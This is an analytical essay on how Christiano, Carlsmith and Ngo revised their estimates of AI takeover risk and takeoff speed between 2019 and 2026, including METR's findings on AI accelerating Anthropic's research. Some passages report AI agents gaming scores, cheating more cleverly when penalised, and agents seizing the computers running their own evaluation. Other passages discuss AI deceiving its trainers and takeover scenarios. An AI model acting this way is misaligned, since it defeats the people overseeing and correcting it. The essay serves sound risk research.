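Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build is the figure most comparable to his earlier estimates of about 10% in 2019 and 10% to 20% in December 2021, and it is in the middle of the 2021 range. His 22% also includes takeovers by later generations of AI, and it isn't clear whether his earlier estimates counted those. His 46% covers far more than alignment, which none of his earlier figures did.

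Christiano may not have changed his mind at all, and a small change would be impossible to detect because the numbers he gives vary from day to day. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but normally because the numbers are an imprecise expression of what he believes. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

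A probability of 33% means odds of about one to two, and 66% means about two to one, so the odds can change by a factor of four in a day with no new information. Christiano didn't give a range for his 22%, but if its odds could also halve or double, he might have said 12% on one day and 36% on another. The difference between 10% in 2019 and 15% in 2023 is smaller than that daily variation.

A change in Christiano's view of takeoff could have been equally hard to detect. On the earlier illustrative figures, even a rise from 30% to 50% in his probability of a fast takeoff would add only about 3.4 points to his overall estimate, too little to notice between two answers given years apart. A reader suggested that he report the average of his daily answers, or the range they usually fall in. If the daily answers were independent, the average of sixteen would vary only a quarter as much as a single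 answer. They probably aren't, since the same argument can stay on someone's mind for weeks, but an average would still be better than a single answer given in an interview.

### If nobody tried to prevent a takeover

Christiano's figures account for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. A commenter on the post put the risk above 95% if efforts to govern AI were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano first replied that he would give perhaps a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build, if nobody tried to avoid it. The comparable figure with realistic efforts was 15%. If people never tried to avoid it, he thought an eventual takeover was 80% to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

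He didn't think "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make AI do what customers want, and he found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. The commenter turned out to be assuming instead that whatever people tried was not enough. That comes close to assuming the disaster, so an answer above 95% is not surprising.

Part of the disagreement was real, though. Christiano said that he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and that no argument had yet persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default. He thought someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would bring the total to 44%.

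By these numbers, Christiano expected people's efforts to prevent about 70% of the takeovers by human-built systems that would otherwise happen. If he still gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance and believed prevention would be useless in one, the risk in a fast takeoff would be at least 50%, assuming that speed doesn't make AI safer. Fast takeoffs alone would then account for all of his 15%, leaving no risk from gradual takeoffs, which he had argued since 2019 are also risky. So either he thought prevention could partly succeed even in a fast takeoff, or he had come to think fast takeoffs less likely than 30%.

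In the commenter's view, takeoff speed matters a great deal, mainly because it determines how much governments would have to do to prevent catastrophe. If a small team working in secret could reach superintelligence in a few months with a few graphics chips, governments would have to intervene drastically to stop every such team. If it took longer and needed more resources, milder measures might be enough. The commenter expected such a team to become a plausible threat eventually, and maybe within a few years.

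### Christiano's takeoff view in 2023

Christiano's list includes no probability of a fast takeoff, and he didn't give takeoff speed as a reason for any of his numbers. His latest published probability of a fast takeoff was still the 30% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022.

A commenter asked how much the estimate depended on timelines and on progress in alignment research. Christiano replied that it had little to do with any research then under way and came from nobody knowing how hard the problem was. The unknowns he listed included whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI would be doing before it could take over. The last is close to a question about takeoff speed. If AI spends years as a capable research assistant too weak to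 seize power, people can use it to work on alignment. They would get little of that help in a very fast takeoff.

His summary of his position also fits his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff. He expected the world to be changing so fast by the time anyone built powerful AI that a lot would happen in the following ten years. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside it would push it back on course. The 24 points of his 46% that don't involve a takeover come largely from this rapid change. That risk would remain even if AI never made a sudden jump, because he expected a gradual takeoff to bring rapid change too.

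Christiano's timeline may have shortened. Patel's introduction to *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 interview, gave Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In early 2022, Christiano had put transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. If both 2040 figures refer to AI of a similar level, his estimate had risen as much as he once said it might if an AI won an Olympiad gold medal, though none had. But a shorter timeline alone needn't change his 20% or 46% estimates, because they cover the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, whenever that happens.

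### An estimate that appears to be Ngo's

A comment under Christiano's post appears to be Ngo's. If so, it gives the probability of catastrophe that Ngo left out of his 2020 report. The commenter called the estimate deliberately basic and said he doesn't usually try to produce accurate numbers for this kind of question.

He put aside 33% for what he called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. Here it means the chance that events won't fit any of the author's categories. For the other 67%, he gave a 10% chance to people misusing AI in a way that is existentially bad, for example to make weapons. He then compared two tasks, solving alignment and taking over the world. Assuming that one of them happens, he thought it 60% likely that somebody would solve alignment first and 40% likely that AI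 would take over first. Multiplying in this order reproduces his totals:

- Misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%
- Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%
- A good outcome: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 36%

Misuse and takeover add up to 31%, which he labelled "doom". His probability that everyone dies was lower, at 15% to 20%, because he imagined many humans living reasonable lives in about half of the takeover scenarios.

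The 31% excludes the 33% assigned to unforeseen outcomes, so quoting it as the author's p(doom) treats all of those outcomes as harmless. The total would be 46% if unforeseen outcomes were as likely to be bad as foreseen ones, and 64% if they were all bad.

His 24% for takeover is almost the same as Christiano's 22%, but he guessed that the similarity mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this field, and he didn't take it as confirmation. That seems right, at least for these two numbers. Someone who thinks takeover is a serious possibility but isn't convinced by the arguments that it's the default will probably say something between 10% and 40%, whatever they believe about the details. He agreed with Christiano, who replied that his own numbers added little beyond the basic stance that takeover could really happen and was not some exotic scenario.

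Christiano and the commenter did differ on catastrophes without a takeover. Christiano's total includes 24 percentage points for these, while the commenter allowed 7 for misuse. The commenter thought the world was very robust and that somebody would have to actively try to derail it.

Takeoff speed isn't an input to this estimate. It would most naturally affect the 60/40 split, since a sudden takeoff would leave less time to solve alignment. If the author's figure for takeover coming first rose from 40% to 60%, his probability of takeover would rise from 24% to 36%, and his total from 31% to 43%. A faster takeoff might not have this effect, because AI that improves quickly might also speed up alignment research. The only thing he named as likely to affect the split was how people decide to deploy AI.

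Ngo's last published statement on takeoff before the 2023 comment was in 2020, when he said he had moved slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. The comment includes no view on takeoff and no earlier estimate to compare with the new one. So even if Ngo wrote it, it can't show whether his estimate changed with his view of takeoff.

### Why GPT-4 frightened someone who had expected it

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, May 2023) describes a pattern Carlsmith had noticed in other people and in himself. When a company releases a new AI system, many people who weren't worried about AI try it and become much more worried. This makes sense if the system is better than they expected, but less so if they had already assumed that AI would improve about this fast.

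Carlsmith knew about scaling laws, which are regularities in how language models improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and he had no particular reason to think the trend would stop. He was still alarmed when he tried one of the newest models. He says he had predicted the model in his head, but in his gut he had still expected life to stay normal.

That April, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith similarly felt more inclined afterward to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had agreed without hesitation. He learned almost nothing unexpected from the paper, so his beliefs should hardly have changed.

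Carlsmith used to treat his lack of gut-level alarm about AI as evidence that the arguments for danger might be wrong. By 2023 he gave it less weight. He argued that people struggle to imagine, at a gut level, conditions very different from the present, like young men who know that war is horrible and are still shocked by the trenches.

### Carlsmith's numerical model

Carlsmith puts the mistake in numbers. Imagine someone who thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

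0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

But GPT-6 is a long way off, and when they think about it from a distance it doesn't frighten them much. They guess 20% for the scary case, which gives

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%

When the scary model arrives, this person's estimate of catastrophe jumps to 50%, although the model is what they expected. Carlsmith uses a bet to show how this can lose them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, and the person now thinks it would be worth $20 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They agree to sell it for $30 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

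The same calculation can average the risk over fast and gradual takeoffs, with "fast takeoff" in place of "scary smart GPT-6". This suggests another way for an estimate of catastrophe to rise without a change in views on takeoff speed. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, has a total estimate of 16%. If they then picture a fast takeoff in detail and realise that they would put the risk at 70% if they saw one coming, their total rises to 28%, even though nothing has happened in the world and they still give a fast takeoff a 30% chance.

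Carlsmith accepts that people can sometimes predict the direction in which they will change their minds. He compares some views of AI risk to a boat trip, using an example from Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, but that doesn't justify raising it now, because you might see the sign and lower your estimate to zero.

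Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in the same position. They should expect to grow more worried as it gets closer, then less worried once it proves harmless. But the increase has a limit, which is two percentage points in the boat example. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign must also have changed their mind about the size of the waterfall.

### Why Carlsmith gave up his 5%

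Carlsmith gave no reason when he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% in May 2022, but he explained the change in the 2023 essay. He had put 65% on somebody being able to build dangerously capable AI systems by 2070, so his 5% implied that if such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident on seeing them that everything would be all right. Fairly soon after releasing the report, he realised that he expected to be "more than 8% scared" of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

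This explanation concerns how dangerous the systems are once they exist and doesn't depend on when or how suddenly they arrive. If he kept the 65%, his probability of catastrophe given such systems had to rise from just under 8% to more than 15% for the total to pass 10%. GPT-4 can't have caused the change, because OpenAI released it ten months after he recorded the higher figure. The essay has no new estimate for 2023, so we can't tell how many percentage points his alarm at the newest models added.

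Carlsmith also considered whether he had received enough worrying evidence between the two estimates to justify more than doubling the first. He thought this was possible, but also that he might simply have been wrong in 2021, in which case the best response was to say "oops". He didn't revisit the six premises to show which of their probabilities he had set too low.

Expecting to be more worried later isn't always a good reason to raise an estimate now. Carlsmith himself gave the example of a person who is afraid of flying. They can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. He was inclined to trust his future reactions to AI because he will have seen more of it by then. He also accepted that those reactions might be calmer than he expected, as when people find that a computer can beat them at chess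 and life goes on much as before. In that case, he thought, his present self should accept the correction.

Carlsmith's 2023 essay doesn't give a probability of a fast takeoff. In 2021 he had called very rapid progress through automated AI research an open question. In 2023 he mentioned the pace of progress only in passing, when he included "slow and gradual and nicely coordinated" progress in a list of things that might reassure a sceptic, along with another slump in AI research and better methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems. So he probably still thought a gradual takeoff safer than a fast one, but he didn't say that his view of takeoff had changed or give that as a reason for abandoning his 5% estimate.

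### How much reassurance gradual progress should bring

Carlsmith's reasoning limits what anyone can claim about evidence from weaker systems. In 2018 he overheard a worried researcher say, roughly, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. He disagrees in the essay, arguing that if seeing some event would raise your estimate, not seeing it has to lower your estimate at least a little.

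Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%. They think there is a 20% chance that researchers will catch weak AI systems plotting against their operators during a gradual takeoff, and they would raise their estimate to 60% if that happened. Then they have to lower it to 35% if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40. If they believe a treacherous AI would behave well while it was weak, they can treat good behaviour as weak evidence of safety, but they still have to count it as some evidence.

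Someone with an extreme estimate should think it very unlikely that they will ever move to a much less extreme one. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%, even though a single impressive AI system or a run of worried experts might be enough to take them there. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever finding evidence that brings them down to 99%.

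Carlsmith warned against applying these rules too strictly to real people, partly because his own worry rises and falls as Christiano's does. Some days he couldn't see how things would go well, and other days he thought the story of AI systems deceiving everyone and seizing power together sounded rather specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their numbers depend on which considerations they're thinking about. If she's right, takeoff speed will affect a person's estimate more on some days than on others. Someone who has just been reading about an intelligence explosion may give a higher number than they would have a week earlier, even if they think one is no more likely.

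## 2025 to 2026: Christiano, Carlsmith and Ngo as AI begins to automate AI research

In 2018 Christiano argued that AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that was excellent at it. In 2021 Carlsmith considered it an open question whether automating AI research would lead to very rapid progress. Neither had much automated AI research to observe at the time. By 2026 AI companies were measuring how much their own systems sped up their research, so people who had published views on takeoff could check them against those measurements.

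### How much AI was speeding up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were on average shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code is only one input to research, and Anthropic did not claim that AI could yet design and build its own successor unaided. It wrote that this wasn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

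Anthropic had set a threshold for stricter precautions, which it would reach when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had in May reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026).

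METR's researchers then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to test scores for unreleased models. They published their findings on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main ones. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

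They were confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) hadn't caused the change. Their best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of it, and without AI's help the company would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's employees thought AI was helping them far more than this. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people can do their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company by the same amount.

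The benchmark figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research that is hard to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make even an ordinary year look like an acceleration. And the public can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

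Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a further objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. This is a reasonable argument for crediting less of the progress to researchers, whether human or AI. It explains less well why progress sped up, since steady growth in compute would have produced steady progress.

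METR's result also left room for dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose forecasts Carlsmith had used in 2021, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. A few days before the report came out, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two positions are close, because the overall rate of progress had roughly doubled, but the threshold concerns only progress attributable to AI, and on METR's central figures AI had multiplied the rate by somewhat less than two.

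### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. In the series behind Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If people supply improvements at a steady rate and k stays fixed below 1, the total rate settles at 1/(1 − k) times the rate from people alone, which is double when k is 0.5.

If AI contributed nothing to the earlier rate and this feedback caused all of the speed-up since then, METR's figure of 1.9 would correspond to a k of about 0.47, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to values between about 0.23 and 0.67. All of these are well below 1, the value at which improvement would continue without limit. They would be lower still if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration.

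This calculation is only limited reassurance, because k could rise as AI does more of the research, and a process heading for an explosion would pass through a doubling first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The researchers found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but they weren't confident of this because they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

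The evidence supports part of Christiano's 2018 case. As he had predicted, an AI that could not run a research programme alone was already speeding up the work of people who could. But we can't infer from this how long the intermediate stage will last, and one year would leave much less time to learn from mistakes than five.

### Christiano's estimate of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the OpenAI company's directors. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, "all things considered", meaning that he had taken into account the precautions he expected people to take. He said he gave these estimates to communicate roughly how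 big he thought the problem was, and that he had no precise model behind them.

His two numbers imply that he expected the danger to grow. A 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three mean a 4% risk in the first year and an average risk of about 6% in each of the next two.

Christiano's argument depended heavily on research automation. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. He was less sure, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AI would directly supply more and better AI researchers. He thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and compute shortages, though he considered the existing evidence very uncertain. In that case, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than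 the roughly nine years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

He wrote that such an explosion would "greatly exacerbate" the risk from misaligned AI, because it would make alignment technically harder and quickly make failure more damaging. In his 2021 answer to Daniel Filan about a closely watched takeoff, he had given speed less importance.

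Journalists presented the statement as a change of heart. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually "and be made safe". He had been more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he had never treated a gradual takeoff as safe. In 2019 he described two ways a gradual takeoff could end in catastrophe, and in 2023 he gave a 22% chance of AI takeover.

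Readers of the statement on LessWrong disagreed about its tone. One thought it stark compared with Christiano's earlier writing, even though he might have softened it because of his position as a director. If he did, the two percentages would be too low, but outsiders can't judge by how much.

### The lectures and interview of November 2026

Two months later, Christiano gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In the first, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

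He declined to put a precise number on "high risk" because there was no reference class and any number would be subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as possible and in the easiest way. He hoped the chance would be much lower because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

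Much of the first lecture concerned alignment. He argued that training AI agents to get high scores produces systems that want high scores and will sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This closely resembles his 2021 example of an employee who cares only about performance reviews. He now also had a real case, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the software company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thought the agents had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, and that they mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and the view of humans as obstacles.

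Mowshowitz, commenting on an interview Christiano gave the following week, thought many people would doubt that an incident like this could grow into a takeover. He listed several ways it could end before then. An AI that had seized control of its grading might stop once it got its reward, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. Christiano's fear depends on how much more capable the agents would be in a future incident. A gradual takeoff would give people more such incidents to study before one became impossible to contain.

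In the second lecture, he said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. BetaKit (2026) reports that he considered machine learning a lot like mathematics, but messier and more dependent on scarce compute. It also attracts more investment, because automating AI research is a major goal of AI companies. He accepted that progress must slow eventually but saw no evidence that it would within four years.

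He also estimated the probability of a sustained acceleration, which is close to a view on takeoff. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said he put it at around two-thirds, up from about 50% two months earlier, though he had low confidence in the data behind the change. The odds went from about 1:1 to 2:1, so he was treating the evidence from those two months as about twice as likely if a sustained acceleration was coming as if it wasn't.

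In the interview with podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he said his sense of how quickly this could go had changed greatly because of how well AI performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because METR and Anthropic had found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Asked about the chance of a takeover within a year, he said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, if nobody slowed down. In his summary, Patel describes this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

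These numbers are reasonably consistent. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence, the one-year risk would be the chance of superintelligence arriving, which was one in three, multiplied by the chance that it led to takeover. At full speed, if that second chance was about half, the risk would be about 17%, which is significantly more than 10%, as he said.

It's harder to tell whether the estimate with precautions had changed since September. Christiano's September figure of 4% for one year was already closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio, so he could have used the same phrase two months earlier. If all the risk came from worlds with sustained acceleration, raising their probability from 50% to two-thirds would multiply the September figures by 4/3, giving about 5% for one year and 20% for three. He is unlikely to have described 5% differently from 4%.

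### Comparing 2026 with 2023

Christiano's 22% from 2023 and his coin flip from 2026 rest on different assumptions, so they don't show that his estimate more than doubled. The 22% allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, while the coin flip assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest route. The table below compares his answers.

| | April to October 2023 | September to November 2026 |
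|---|---|---|
| Takeover without serious efforts to avoid it | About 50% for systems that humans build | About 50% if developers build AI as fast and easily as possible |
| Takeover with the efforts he expected | 15% for systems that humans build, 22% including systems those build; no deadline | 4% within one year and 15% within three, for irreversible loss of control |
| Timeline | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About one in three for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
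| Takeoff | No new figure; 30% for a fast takeoff in early 2022 | Sustained acceleration up from 50% to about two-thirds |

The conditions in the top row nearly match. The 2023 version assumed that nobody tried to avoid a takeover. Building AI in the "easiest way", as in the 2026 version, presumably still includes ordinary commercial efforts to make it do what customers want, which should make that version slightly less dangerous. But the 2026 version also assumes the greatest possible speed, which the 2023 version didn't, and that should make it more dangerous. The 50% estimate from 2023 excluded takeover by systems that other AIs build, while the 2026 definition of takeover doesn't exclude them.

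None of these differences is large compared with the imprecision of the numbers. Christiano's answers already varied widely from day to day in 2023, and a coin flip is a very rough estimate. Nothing he said suggests that he had come to see unguarded AI development as more dangerous overall than he did in 2023.

That is a little surprising, because in between he had become more confident that AI progress would accelerate, and AI agents had behaved roughly as he feared. Both might have raised the number. He may have expected such behaviour and so learned little from it. He may also have found reasons for hope that offset it, or 50% may have been a rough enough estimate to cover his beliefs in both years. The numbers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

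The change in his estimates that allow for precautions is more informative. His 15% from 2023 covered takeover, at any time, by systems that humans build. In September 2026 he gave the same 15% to losing control within three years. His total with no deadline must also include any risk after September 2029, so it is at least 15% and could be much higher. It could still be about 22%, but only if roughly two-thirds of the risk fell within those three years.

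Christiano's 2023 and 2026 estimates can be roughly compared over periods ending around 2030. Patel's summary of their 2023 interview lists Christiano's estimate as 15% by 2030 but doesn't define the event. If the event was AI powerful enough to take over, and such AI would do so 22% of the time, his 2023 estimate implies a takeover risk of about 3.3% by 2030. In September 2026 he gave 15% for a period ending a few months before 2030, about four and a half times as much. He may have thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, but even if he had expected such AI to take over half the time, the 2023 figure would be 7.5%, half the later one.

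On these assumptions, the estimate for the years before 2030 at least doubled, while the estimate for unguarded development stayed about the same. The clearest change is that he expected the danger sooner.

The two 2026 figures also limit how likely he could have thought developers were to take the fastest and easiest route. If the coin flip covers the same three years as the 15%, he can't have put that chance above 30%, because the risk from that route alone would then exceed 15%. If the coin flip has a later deadline, the limit is looser. Either way, most of the difference between 50% and 15% comes from restraint that, in his view, developers and governments had yet to show. He wrote in September that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

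### Timelines, takeoff speed or both

Christiano has shortened his timelines. In the interview with Patel, he said the most obvious error in his predictions was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists him among several people who revised their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz also thought that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described in November was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

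Christiano's view of takeoff speed is harder to follow because he no longer expresses it in terms of his 2018 test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A takeoff with superintelligence in 2027 could still count as slow by that test. For example, world output might grow by 3% in 2026, 5% in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 50% in 2029, then double within a single year for the first time in 2030. Output would have slightly more than doubled in the four years to 2029, so the takeoff would be slow, even though superintelligence arrived in the second year with little sign of it beforehand in the economy. If output instead grew by 3%, then 5%, then 100%, the takeoff would be fast.

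The two sequences are identical for the first two years, then differ in how quickly people or AI systems put the new abilities to use in factories, farms and offices. Christiano's 2018 test measures the speed of this adoption as much as progress in AI, so someone could expect an extremely rapid intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories and still call the takeoff slow. That kind of slow takeoff would offer little of the reassurance that a gradual one is supposed to bring. In 2018 Christiano had expected AI to disrupt the economy before the most powerful systems arrived. By giving a one in three chance of superintelligence by late 2027, he was assigning a large probability to a world with hardly any time for that disruption to happen first.

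Christiano does seem to expect a faster transition in calendar time than he once did. In December 2021 he thought one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. If METR's doubling at Anthropic counts as the starting point, superintelligence by November 2027 would fall at about the short end of that range. But a doubling at one company, in one kind of work, is much less than a doubling of human productivity in general. If that general doubling has not yet happened, he now gives a substantial chance to a transition shorter than his old minimum of one year.

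He also described a much more sudden feedback loop in 2026 than in 2021. In 2021 he expected AI productivity to double in about six months once AI matched the human researchers. In 2026 he thought the six months after full automation could bring more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress, at least 18 times the previous average rate. Full automation is a more advanced stage than matching one team, because companies could run very many copies, so he could have held both opinions at once.

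The strongest evidence is his move from 50% to two-thirds for sustained acceleration, because he reported both numbers himself and gave reasons. Within two months, he had come to think a rapid feedback loop more likely. This doesn't mean he had more than doubled his probability of a fast takeoff, which he put at 30% in 2018 and 2022, because sustained acceleration is a different event. He had therefore changed his mind about both timelines and takeoff, but only the change in timelines is large enough to be certain.

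His estimate of near-term danger moved in the same direction as this takeoff view, and research automation was his main reason for both. This is the closest his published statements come to showing that his catastrophe estimate followed his takeoff view. But the same evidence also led him to expect superintelligence sooner, and a shorter timeline alone would have raised a one-year or three-year risk estimate. To separate the two effects, he would have to estimate the chance of a takeover if full automation came in 2028 and progress afterwards was slow.

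He has at least made clear that he thinks developers can reduce the danger by going more slowly. Patel summarises his proposal as a pause in algorithmic progress until the laboratories can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without that protection, he feared, a company that noticed its AI going wrong would be unable to stop, because a rival could steal the same system and continue. A slower takeoff alone would not solve this problem. In his account, the extra time is useful if companies and governments spend it on security and learning when to stop, much as Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on researchers fixing the failures they saw.

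### Carlsmith's premises when the systems exist

Carlsmith's most recent estimate for a defined event with a deadline is the "more than 10%" by 2070 that he recorded in May 2022, so he has no later pair of figures that can be tested as Christiano's can.

His six premises are still useful for working out what the evidence of 2026 should do to an estimate like his. Someone who now considers the first two certain (that people can build the dangerous systems and have strong incentives to do so), and keeps his 2021 probabilities for the other four, would calculate

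0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

This is nearly twice the original 5.1%. It is higher because the systems have arrived or are about to, and it requires no new opinion about alignment or takeoff.

Their arrival also makes the total more sensitive to takeoff speed. In the invented example, certainty of a fast takeoff raises premise 5 from 40% to 70%. That change raised the 2021 total by about four points, from 5.1% to 9%. With the first two premises certain, the same change raises the total by more than seven points, from 9.9% to about 17%. Speed matters only if somebody builds the systems, so a person's opinion about it affects the total more as that comes to seem more likely.

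The reactions to METR's report also resemble the alarm at expected events that Carlsmith described in 2023. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some prominent members of the AI safety community said the findings made them feel physically ill. Mowshowitz was impatient with this because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he thought anyone who believed them should have changed their estimates then.

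Some people changed their minds without making Carlsmith's mistake. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so a finding of roughly 2 was new information to them. For someone who had already expected that result, the report should have changed little besides their confidence.

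### Ngo after OpenAI

Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, interviewed Ngo when Ngo had left OpenAI and was working independently. At OpenAI, Ngo had worked on forecasting the abilities and risks of advanced AI. He told Hsu that since joining DeepMind he had been trying to work out what people mean by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk are based on, and that everyone had turned out to be more confused about these questions than he had expected.

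Hsu contrasted the careful calibration that physicists demand of one another with the exaggerated confidence he met in Silicon Valley. Ngo replied that physicists can hold such standards because they have long worked in a well-understood domain. He saw some academic fields as so attached to precision that they couldn't discuss many interesting questions, and others as having given up on precision altogether, and he wanted to know how to get the benefits of both. This is consistent with the 2023 comment, apparently his, that gave a probability of catastrophe but expressed doubt that such numbers were informative.

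Ngo had said in 2020 that what happens once AIs do most AI research would be the most important evidence about takeoff in the long run. That evidence was only beginning to appear. METR found that people at one company still directed the research and used AI as an assistant. A doubling under those conditions shows that AI can speed up research, which Ngo never disputed, but it doesn't yet show whether the gains from one generation of AI researchers to the next will grow or shrink.

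Even if Ngo gave a carefully defined new estimate of the chance of catastrophe, there would be no confirmed earlier figure to compare it with. The 31% in the 2023 comment appears to be his, but this is unconfirmed.

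## 2025 to 2026: estimates at MIRI, the AI Futures Project and elsewhere

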